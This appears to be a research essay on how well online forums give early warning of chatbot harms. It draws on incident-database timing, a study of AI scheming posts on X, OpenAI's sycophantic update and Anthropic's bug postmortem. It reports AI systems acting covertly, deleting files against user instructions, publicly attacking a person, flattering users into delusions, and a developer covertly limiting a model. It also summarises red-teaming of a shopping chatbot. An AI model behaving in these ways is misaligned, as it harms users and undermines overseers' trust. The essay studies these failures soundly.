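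*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that the man arrived at the emergency room convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and at first mentioned neither the bromide nor ChatGPT, so he was in no position to warn anyone. His doctors identified the poisoning, and their report seems to have been the first public account of the case. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* dates the report to 5 August 2025, at least seven months after he entered hospital. News sites covered it the same week, including 404 Media in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

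The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates the bromide case, *Incident 1166*, to the day the journal report was published, so delays calculated from AIID's dates leave out those seven months or more. The entry has a lower number than the one editors created on 25 August for the shared conversations. If AIID numbers its entries in order, editors added the bromide case within 20 days of the journal report.

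In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said it had safety teams working to reduce risks and had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. The statement did not announce a specific fix.

| | Chat titles | Shared conversations | Bromide poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 20 March 2023 | Archived by June 2024 | 2024 |
| First known forum post | 20 March 2023 | None known | None known |
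| First known news report | Later that week | 30 July 2025 | Week of 5 August 2025 |
| Action by OpenAI | Took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 | Removed the option by 5 August 2025 | General statement |
| AIID entry | Date not shown | 25 August 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 August 2025 |

In each case, the first warning came from whoever was best placed to notice the harm. Strange titles appeared on users' own screens, so users reported them. The shared conversations were visible mainly to people who searched for them, and the bromide showed up in a hospital's tests. This suggests that forums are most likely to give early warning of faults that users can see.

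### How long does AIID take to add an incident?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) usually adds an incident after the first news report. No published measurement of this delay appears to exist. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that pursue hidden goals, gives it as days, weeks or even months, but without measurements. AIID's "Reporting Lag" page covers the time between an incident and its first published report, not the time from that report to AIID's entry.

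The public dates of three chatbot incidents give some idea:

- On 8 November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed a Reuters report from 5 November about a student who allegedly used Google's Gemini to plan a suicide attempt. The delay was three days.
- The bromide case probably took no more than 20 days from the publication of the journal report.
- The shared conversations took 26 days from the Fast Company article.

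Other incidents took longer to be listed. The story about the AI note-taking tool that added false drug use to a patient's record came out on 14 August 2026, and the AI Incident Database listed it 35 days later. In September 2026 the database also listed an October 2022 article about a police officer who had used licence-plate cameras to stalk his wife. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2024), written by an editor of the database, notes that some of the latest additions were a few years old.

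Submissions can also wait a long time for an editor. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that many of the links sent in without a full report had been in the review queue for one to two years, and almost as many for less than a month. These figures are old, and AIID now adds incidents faster. It added 46 in August and September 2024 (23 a month) and, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), 148 from May to July 2026 (about 49 a month). It is unclear whether the typical delay has become shorter, because the number of submissions may have grown too.

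Researchers could settle much of this with AIID's own data. According to Richards and colleagues, its records include the date of each incident and the dates each report was published and submitted. The median delay for chatbot incidents would be more useful than the average, which a few very old stories could distort.

### What can three cases prove?

The dates of all three cases are available because the cases became well known. If forum users describe a harm that no journalist covers, there is no news report to compare with their posts. Choosing only harms that made the news therefore leaves out those for which forums might be most useful.

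A forum was clearly first in one of the three cases. Even if the cases had been picked at random, three would be too few to estimate how often forums are first, because the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 91% of all cases.

Searching backward from a known harm can also make a forum look like a better source of early warnings than it is. Suppose that on 2% of days, someone on r/ChatGPT mistakenly reports seeing a stranger's conversation. The chance of at least one such post in the 60 days before a real leak is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. An investigator looking for early signs of the leak would probably find an unrelated post that looked like a warning.

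Researchers can also miss an early forum post. A Reddit user may have complained in 2024 about finding ChatGPT conversations on Google, and the post may have received no replies or since disappeared. Failing to find such a post is only weak evidence that nobody wrote one.

All three cases also involve ChatGPT, which journalists follow closely. Reporters might take much longer to notice forum posts about a fault in a less popular chatbot, or the chatbot might have so few users that nobody would post about the fault.

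## How far can forum posts and answers be relied on?

Early warnings from forums are of little use if most of the posts are wrong. The best-measured search of public posts for AI incidents is *Scheming in the wild*, by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They searched X for scheming-related behaviour, in which an AI system acts covertly or against its user's wishes, such as a coding assistant that deletes files after the user has told it not to. X is not a forum and the researchers were not looking for privacy harms, but their results still show how much sifting such a search needs and how hard it is to check the posts it finds.

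### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected posts on X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9.

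| Stage | Number | Share of posts collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | 100% |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.026% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 0.021% |

This is about one incident for every 4,900 posts.

The score measures how strong the evidence is, not how much harm the AI system did. A claim with no screenshot or transcript should score too low to count, though at least one was counted. To score 5, a post needs clear evidence, and scheming has to be more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence can be partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 7 is for evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. If the researchers had required a score of at least 6 instead of 5, they would have reported 182 incidents.

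To remove duplicates, software first grouped posts with similar wording, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. One story accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of the total. In another group, the software had merged six posts about the same assistant deleting data, but the posts described six separate events.

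The researchers may have split another group of posts too finely. They counted five posts about one coding tool as five incidents, but in their appendix, they describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, one as a follow-up to another listed event, and one as a round-up of several tools' mistakes. The database deletion seems to be one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the search began. These errors hardly affect the total, but they show that a post's date can be a poor guide to the incident's date.

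### How good were the scores?

Two experts scored 52 of the posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' combined scores, at 0.77.

These figures are respectable, but they don't show how well the model separates a 4 from a 5, which matters most because that one point decides whether a post counts. The agreement measure (quadratic weighted kappa) penalises disagreements by their square, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference, and a model that often confused a 4 with a 5 could still do well. It is also easier to agree with the average of two people's scores than with either person's, because averaging removes some of their individual quirks, so the model's 0.77 is weak evidence that it judges posts better than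 a person does.

The bigger problem is how the researchers chose the 52 posts. They picked them to include examples of each behaviour they had found, but fewer than one in 200 screened posts in the full collection scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly accepted only 0.25% of the 183,420 screened posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895. A test of 52 posts cannot detect such a small error rate. Even if the model had judged 52 irrelevant posts and rejected them all, the result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

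The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many, while the number of screened posts grew only 1.7-fold. They suggest several reasons, including more capable models, wider use of AI agents and changes in what people report. The count has not risen steadily since then. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives over 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly twice June's total, so June must have been well below the 319 of February and March, unless the method had changed.

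According to the researchers, AIID captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they identified. They give no number and do not explain how they matched the two lists. The claim is plausible, but it does not mean that AIID missed hundreds of harms, because the X study also counts misbehaviour that left nobody worse off. The researchers describe most of the harms they did find as minor or easy to reverse. AIM covers the whole study and its nearly 700 cases in a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

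### Why rare harms produce false alarms

Suppose a million forum posts include 200 real reports of a privacy leak. A filter catches 90% of the real reports and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts:

- real reports flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- other posts flagged: 999,800 × 0.01 = 9,998

The filter classifies 99% of the posts correctly, but only 180 of the 10,178 posts it flags are real reports, a precision of 1.8%. Someone reading the flagged posts would go through about 57 for each real report.

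The filter's precision is low because other posts outnumber real reports by about 5,000 to one. Even if it found all 200 real reports, its precision would be only 2%. For half of the flagged posts to be real reports, the filter would have to reduce its false alarms from one in 100 irrelevant posts to about one in 5,550.

A second filter can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is also as accurate as the first, it keeps 162 of the 180 real reports and only about 100 of the 9,998 false ones, which raises precision to 62%. In practice, a post that misleads one filter is more likely to mislead another. If the second filter wrongly accepts 20% of the false reports that got past the first, about 2,000 of them remain and precision is 7.5%. The second check is therefore more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as the company's logs or a reply from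 the person who posted, than if another language model reads the same words.

### Honest mistakes and missing context

Most of the false reports in such a search would probably come from people who believe what they write. The r/ChatGPT users who thought ChatGPT was reading their phone's location are an example. Several of the reports from X in the scheming study include a confession that the AI system made after the user challenged it. Such confessions are weak evidence of a motive, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and may confess to whatever the user suspects. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning some models display may not reflect how the models reached their answers. They also say that misunderstood instructions could explain the most serious losses of data.

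For early warning, it matters more that a post is right about what an assistant did than about why. If an assistant has deleted someone's files, the developer should want to know, whether the cause was disobedience or confusion.

A post without a transcript is harder to judge. The researchers collected only posts with an image or a shared conversation, but many Reddit posts describe a conversation in the user's own words. A screenshot is better evidence, though it may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a character. A link to the shared conversation is better still, because it shows more of the exchange and the user cannot edit the chatbot's words. But someone complaining about a privacy harm has a good reason not to publish the conversation, so these reports may lack the best evidence.

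Screenshots can also be fake. In June 2024, a viral post on X appeared to show an error message from a Russian propaganda account that had run out of ChatGPT credits. OpenAI said in *Hoax* (2024) that its models could not have produced the message, although the same account had used them to write earlier posts. Ordinary readers could not have checked this because only OpenAI had the records.

### A hoax with 86,000 upvotes

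In January 2026, a new Reddit account posted a false report about an automated system, presented as a confession by a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company. According to the post, an algorithm gave drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who seemed most desperate. The case is well documented, though it did not involve a chatbot.

Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton tried to check the post. The supposed engineer sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next day, an 18-page technical document with charts and formulas. Newton initially found the document convincing. But the source made spelling mistakes that weren't in the original post, and couldn't suggest a colleague who might explain the document. Newton then used Gemini to check the badge photo for the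 invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated images, and found it. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source ended the conversation. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also pointed out mistakes in the document.

By then the post had 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Pringle (2026) reported that the chief executive of DoorDash, a delivery company that the post had not named, had publicly condemned the alleged practice. In *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, Jones (2026) wrote that some news outlets also gave the allegations credibility. A hoax that gets into the news could also become an entry in an incident database.

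Newton points out that such a document would once have been credible partly because it took so long to write. AI can now produce one in minutes. A long, detailed post is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, unless someone else can check the details.

### Copied stories and waves of complaint

The number of posts can also mislead. In November 2025, many people believed that Google was using their Gmail messages to train Gemini. Vice traces the uproar to an article that the security company Malwarebytes published on 20 November. Google denied the claim the next day, and Malwarebytes withdrew it. Spam Resource's *No, Google is not using your Gmail inbox to train Gemini* (2025) describes the warning as "all over Reddit" and explains that Gmail has long scanned messages to filter spam and sort mail. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* quotes a statement in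 which Google also said it had not changed anyone's settings.

A thousand posts that repeat one article contain only one observation, and in this case that observation was wrong. Anyone counting reports should therefore ask how many of the writers saw something themselves.

Viral warnings are not always wrong. Briceño (2025), of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, examined three that were circulating that month:

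- A post on X, with 1.6 million views, told people that Meta would start feeding their private messages to its AI. This was wrong, although Meta does train its AI on public posts.
- An Instagram post from 8 November, with more than 146,000 likes, told people that Google had just given its AI access to all their email. This was exaggerated. Gemini's new research tool needed the user's permission, but other AI features in Gmail were on by default in the US. A lawsuit over Gemini's access to private messages had also begun.
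- An Instagram post with more than 18,000 likes told people that LinkedIn would start using their data to train AI. This was largely right, though LinkedIn excluded private messages.

The more accurate of the two Instagram posts had about an eighth as many likes as the other. Two posts are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason not to treat a post's popularity as a measure of its accuracy.

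Waves of complaint after a product change are also difficult to interpret, because some users may simply prefer what they are used to, and others start looking for faults once they hear about the change. But the complaints may be justified. In June 2026, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" after it released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a day after the release that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's use for AI research and had withdrawn the policy. The best way to settle such a dispute is to give the same tasks to the old and new versions, if the old one is still available.

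### How many posts do chatbots write?

Chatbots may have written some of the posts about chatbots. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a program to recognise AI-written text and applied it to about 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments.

| Site | January 2022 | Latest month | Human-written texts wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
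| Quora answers | 2.06% | 38.95% (October 2024) | 1.36% |
| Reddit comments | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

The program's mistakes could account for most of the Reddit figure, and the true share may have been about 1%. The mistakes make little difference to the Quora figure. By late 2024, anyone reading Quora for people's own experiences had to allow for more than a third of the answers being AI-written. Sun and colleagues did not test Quora's questions, which matter more than answers for early warning.

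La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little AI-written text on Reddit between 2022 and 2024. They examined 51 popular subreddits and counted only long texts that their detector rated as at least 99% likely to be AI-written, so they probably missed a lot of AI-written text. The highest monthly share they list is 8.5% of long comments, on r/teenagers in February 2023. Subreddits on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very little.

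These figures are now old, and AI-written text has spread quickly elsewhere. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

Ibrahim and Zaki used more recent Reddit data, up to November 2025, and found that the share of AI-written comments had not risen more in advice communities than in hobby communities. This comparison would not reveal an increase that affected both equally. Their detectors also needed at least 200 characters, which excluded many short replies.

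AI-written posts can be true. Someone who writes poor English may ask a chatbot to describe a real leak clearly, and a filter that removed all AI-written posts would lose that report. Detectors are also known to wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers more often than that of native writers, so such a filter could remove posts that some people wrote entirely themselves.

### Are the answers right?

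*Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) found that people who describe a problem on a forum want to make sense of what happened, get step-by-step guidance and, often, feel less worried. A wrong answer can harm the person who asked and can also prevent an early warning. If someone sees a stranger's conversations in their chatbot account and is told in the first reply that a hacker must have their password, they may change the password and never mention the problem again.

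No study seems to have measured the accuracy of forum answers about chatbot harms. The closest evidence, on general security advice, is mixed.

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answer posts containing security-related code and found 785 secure and 644 insecure. The insecure ones had more views, and a writer's reputation on the site was a poor guide to whether the code was safe. This may be because insecure code often works, so a programmer who copies it may upvote the answer long before anyone exploits the weakness.

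Simple, general advice seems to be more reliable. *Please help share!* (2022) examined security and privacy advice on Twitter during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The ten most common pieces included the top four from an earlier study of advice for people with little technical knowledge. But good general advice, such as installing updates, would not help someone find out why a chatbot had shown them another person's data.

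The evidence for Reddit is indirect. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to test how well chatbots answer questions about privacy, safety and security. It included 450 questions, 50 on each of nine topics such as scams, harassment and hacked accounts, reworded to protect the people who posted them. For each question, experts listed the points a good answer should include and the mistakes it should avoid. A language model used these lists to mark the answers, and its marks correlated well (0.85) with the experts' marks.

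The researchers put each question to each of 18 models five times. The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT-5.0, scored 87%. Answers about scams scored highest (88%), and those about reporting or removing content scored lowest (77%). But 14% of the answers, about one in seven, scored below 65%, while the paper's summary gives the figure as "one in ten". The share ranged from 7% for GPT-5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

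Some of the poor answers were dangerous. Most models explained how to remove spyware but did not warn that its sudden disappearance could provoke a violent partner. Others recommended copying a file into an encrypted vault without mentioning that the original would remain on the computer.

HelpBench scored only chatbots, so it does not show whether people on Reddit would have done better. The researchers report that their experts rarely used advice from Reddit when writing the marking lists, because of its "limited utility and accuracy". This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from experienced specialists, but it is not a measurement. The obvious next step would be to mark the top Reddit reply to each of the 450 questions in the same way.

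### Is a reason to investigate enough?

Arguably, these limits on reliability matter little, because a signal only has to justify an investigation. Medicine regulators accept unverified reports from patients on the same principle. *Scheming in the wild* makes this argument about its own data.

Whether the argument works depends on what an investigation costs. It is worth checking a post if:

chance that the report is real × harm that a check could prevent > cost of the check

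At a precision of 1.8%, someone has to check about 57 posts to find one real report. An engineer with access to the company's logs who needs five minutes per post would take less than five hours, which is a short time for finding a leak. A journalist who needs two days per post would take 113 days. Posts that are a good source of warnings for a company can therefore be a poor source for an outsider.

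The argument is also weaker once the warning is public. If a private check finds nothing, the only loss is the time it took. But the Gmail alarm led people to turn off useful features, and another such alarm might make them less willing to believe a true one. Someone can also use AI to produce hoax reports faster than anyone can investigate them.

Investigators can save work by starting with reports that contain something they can test. In the highest-scoring incident in the X study, for example, the person the AI agent had publicly attacked described what happened, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which contained no request for such behaviour. Because these sources were separate and had different evidence, they were less likely to share a mistake than three people relying on the same screenshot.

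### When do other users correct a mistake?

Other users are most helpful when they can test a claim themselves, as they could with the strange chat titles in March 2023. If a post describes a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot reveal private files, readers can try it and report the result. But a failed attempt proves little if the fault affects only some accounts or the company has already fixed it.

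Voting is a poor check on accuracy when readers can judge only whether a story sounds right. The delivery hoax confirmed what many people already believed about delivery companies, and it kept gaining votes while sceptics in the comments pointed out that the writer's English had suddenly got worse. La Cava and colleagues found that AI-written comments on Reddit attract about as many votes as human ones, so voting does not filter them out. Readers may also vote down a true report of a rare fault because nobody else has seen it.

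Follow-up questions are more useful than votes because they can produce new evidence. For a suspected leak, another user could ask:

- When did it happen, and in which version of the chatbot?
- Does anyone else use the same account or device?
- Could the text come from an old conversation or an uploaded file?
- Does the chatbot give the same details in a new conversation?
- Do the details belong to a real person, as far as one can tell without contacting them or publishing their data?

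Follow-up questions can distinguish a leak from a shared family account or an invented address within a few minutes, but only if the person who posted comes back to answer them.

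## Do forum reports reach developers, and do developers act on them?

Developers read what users write about their chatbots, and sometimes they change a product within days. No study appears to have measured how often this happens, so the evidence comes from individual cases, most involving OpenAI. OpenAI has acted fastest when it could undo a recent change, and much more slowly when a harm had built up over months.

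### How can a post reach a developer?

A forum report reaches a developer most directly when an employee reads the post. According to Dai, Garcia and colleagues, OpenAI employees often talk to users online, and the company's leaders have held several question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, apparently starting in 2024.

One of these sessions produced the clearest known case of Reddit users getting OpenAI to reverse a decision. On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Sam Altman took questions on r/ChatGPT and, in response to complaints, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that many of the people complaining were emotionally attached to GPT-4o, and that experts consider GPT-5 safer. Restoring GPT-4o may therefore not have been the safest choice for the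 most vulnerable users.

OpenAI's staff knew of worrying posts before ChatGPT existed. Around 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology and began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that distraught users wrote on social media forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. A colleague tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. After an internal argument, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The posts were only part of the evidence, so their influence on the decision is unclear.

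Users can also write to the company directly, but their message may not get past the support desk. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks persuading a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025) read more than a million words of the conversation and described in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* what happened when Brooks tried to report it. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it cannot do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He answered that this was a serious report of psychological harm and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt went no better.

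Brooks's report was much better evidence than most forum posts because it was first-hand, included the whole conversation, and came from someone who was available to answer questions. OpenAI received it, but Adler found no sign that it reached anyone who could change ChatGPT.

The buttons for rating an answer are easier to use, and they link a complaint to an exact conversation and version of the chatbot, which a forum post rarely does. A serious weakness is that people rate whether they like an answer, so someone whose delusion ChatGPT has just confirmed may give that answer a good rating.

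Journalists and researchers can also bring complaints to developers' attention. OpenAI stopped letting search engines find shared conversations within a week of the first known news report, and Morris linked the decision to a growing number of privacy complaints. Researchers have been slower. Dai, Garcia and colleagues published their findings in June 2026, 20 months after their program would have raised its alert about emotional reliance.

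Lawsuits can force a company to respond, but usually after someone has been seriously harmed. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. It had tested several candidate versions on small groups of users, who preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off" because it flattered users and was too eager to keep talking.

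OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. During training, a model learns to give answers that earn a high score, and OpenAI combines several scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release.

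Users complained at once. One asked ChatGPT, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints on X may have hastened this decision, but OpenAI's account does not show that they did. The company wrote that it had spent the weekend monitoring usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but did not name X or any forum.

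Some of the complaints may also predate the update. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and two of the posts that Dai, Raji and colleagues cite as examples date from 18 and 19 April. That is about a week before the release, so they must concern an earlier version. This would fit Altman's later comment that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

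The late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and programming. The public complaints helped remove the worst version, but hundreds of millions of people went back to one with a milder form of the same fault.

### The delusions of spring 2025

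At about the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Some of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the late-April update could not have been the only cause. Rolling Stone and later The New York Times reported on them.

OpenAI had already received a warning by email. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders got puzzling messages from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some senior staff to look into the messages. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

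OpenAI also had evidence from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, since people who are already unhappy may use ChatGPT more. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to a passage of the New York Times investigation reproduced by MIT Media Lab. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

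| | Flattering update | Delusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning inside OpenAI | Staff testers, before the release | Emails to executives, March 2025 |
| Where users complained | Mostly X, some on Reddit | Reddit |
| First major change to ChatGPT | Withdrawal began on 28 April 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Delay | Three days after the full release | At least four months after the emails |
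| Later changes | Tests for sycophancy before release | Better recognition of distress, searches for talk of self-harm, alerts for parents |

### Why was one response so much faster?

Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, likes and reposts on X roughly showed how many people had noticed the problem and agreed that it mattered, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features told individual stories, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions. Second, the flattery was much easier to fix, because OpenAI could return to an earlier version.

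The second reason fits OpenAI's account well. The company knew which update had caused the problem and still had the previous version. It had no earlier version to go back to that would fix the delusions, which could develop over hundreds of messages and had several possible causes, including the user's existing illness.

The first reason is harder to test. Reddit users also complained about the flattery, and one of the examples Dai, Raji and colleagues cite is a thread on r/OpenAI. More importantly, OpenAI's leaders knew about the strange conversations in March, before most of the press coverage. More complaints on forums might have made them act sooner. They still didn't know how large the problem was, but they could have measured it by searching their own records.

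Two other differences could explain the delay equally well. People who disliked the flattery complained about their own conversations, while people with delusions were often delighted with theirs, so the complaints came from relatives. The company also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because the updates that made ChatGPT more agreeable had increased its use. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two episodes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

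Dai, Raji and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had published nothing that explicitly addressed the delusions, and they saw no reason to expect that it would. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported. OpenAI has since said that giving its GPT-5.5 Instant model more context from earlier conversations improved the model's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These figures come from the company's own tests, which outsiders can't easily check against what users experience.

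### Anthropic's three bugs

A developer can read complaints, take them seriously and still be unable to tell what is wrong. Anthropic described such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Between August and early September, three separate faults in its computer systems intermittently made Claude's answers worse.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more faults followed in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

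Anthropic wrote that the reports in early August were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are poor anyway, and the fault spoils every answer it affects. If it affects 0.8% of answers, the share of poor answers rises to about 5.8%, which hardly anyone would notice. If it affects 16%, the share rises to about 20%.

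The company began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It released a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and needed almost two more weeks to apply it everywhere. Several things slowed the diagnosis:

- The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different services, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.
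- Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

The last of these is the most useful for anyone designing a warning system. Anthropic knew about the complaints and had a record of its own changes, but had no good way to match the two. A post that gives the date, the product and the exact request helps an engineer in this position far more than ten posts that call Claude stupid.

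But users are often wrong about versions. One ChatGPT user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* praised the April release of GPT-4o for not being sycophantic and blamed versions released after May. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which the most flattering update came out in April. The user may have noticed a real change but misremembered when it happened.

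In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and publishing cases in which its models misbehave, and disclosed six, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The framework covers models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. A report from a user who has become dependent on ChatGPT, or has seen a stranger's data, would not obviously fit. The closest recent parallel to the April 2025 withdrawal is Anthropic's quick reversal over Claude Fable 5, but the complaints there came from AI researchers and developers, who are much more likely than an ordinary Reddit user to get a company's attention.

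### What can developers use?

Researchers have tried to turn users' complaints into something developers can act on. In 2021, Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way people on social media were already testing algorithms, comparing results and building on each other's findings. The same year, Twitter held a contest for the public to find bias in its image-cropping software. Shen and colleagues chose cases that were already prominent, so their work shows that users can find faults but not how often developers fix them.

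The users who detected ChatGPT's flattery audited it in the same informal way. Some compared versions, and some noticed that it reversed its answer when they reworded the question.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to make such testing more systematic. They first watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", then tried the same request with the man in the US and in Africa to see whether the car changed. Participants found it helpful to see such results side by side. They found more to comment on when they tested places, jobs and hobbies they knew, but most did not think to do this until the researchers told them to.

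The finished website let people compare images, see what others had found, write structured reports, and discuss and verify each other's findings. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to test Stable Diffusion. The researchers then showed the results to 10 industry practitioners who worked on generative AI, who found the reports insightful and could imagine using the website in their own work.

This is encouraging, but it is easier to imagine using a report than to fix a product because of it. The participants had also agreed to look for harm and had tools to help them, unlike someone who posts on Reddit after a bad experience with a chatbot.

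In a later study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without AI help. The AI suggested things to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports, and the person decided what to submit. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without the AI and 14.2% with it.

The AI's suggestions introduced people to new kinds of attack but sometimes narrowed what they tried next. People often accepted its judgments and drafts with few changes. If forum users began writing their complaints with similar AI help, the posts would probably be easier to read but less independent of one another.

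The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a summary of failures, the practitioners wanted to know how people had found each failure and which parts of the product they had tested. After a repair, they needed to be able to repeat a successful attack to check that it no longer worked.

The r/ChatGPT user whose custom GPT kept revealing its instructions wrote a nearly ideal report by this standard. A post about a partner's growing dependence on a chatbot can be just as accurate and describe a far more serious harm, but an engineer cannot reproduce that harm. Developers who act only on what they can reproduce will tend to fix small technical faults first.

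### Do developers need forums at all?

Developers have the conversations themselves, so they may have little to learn from forum posts about them. If 0.07% of 800 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, that is 560,000 people a week, while r/ChatGPT receives only about 750 posts a week on all subjects. A search of the conversations can also find people who would never post, such as the man who took sodium bromide.

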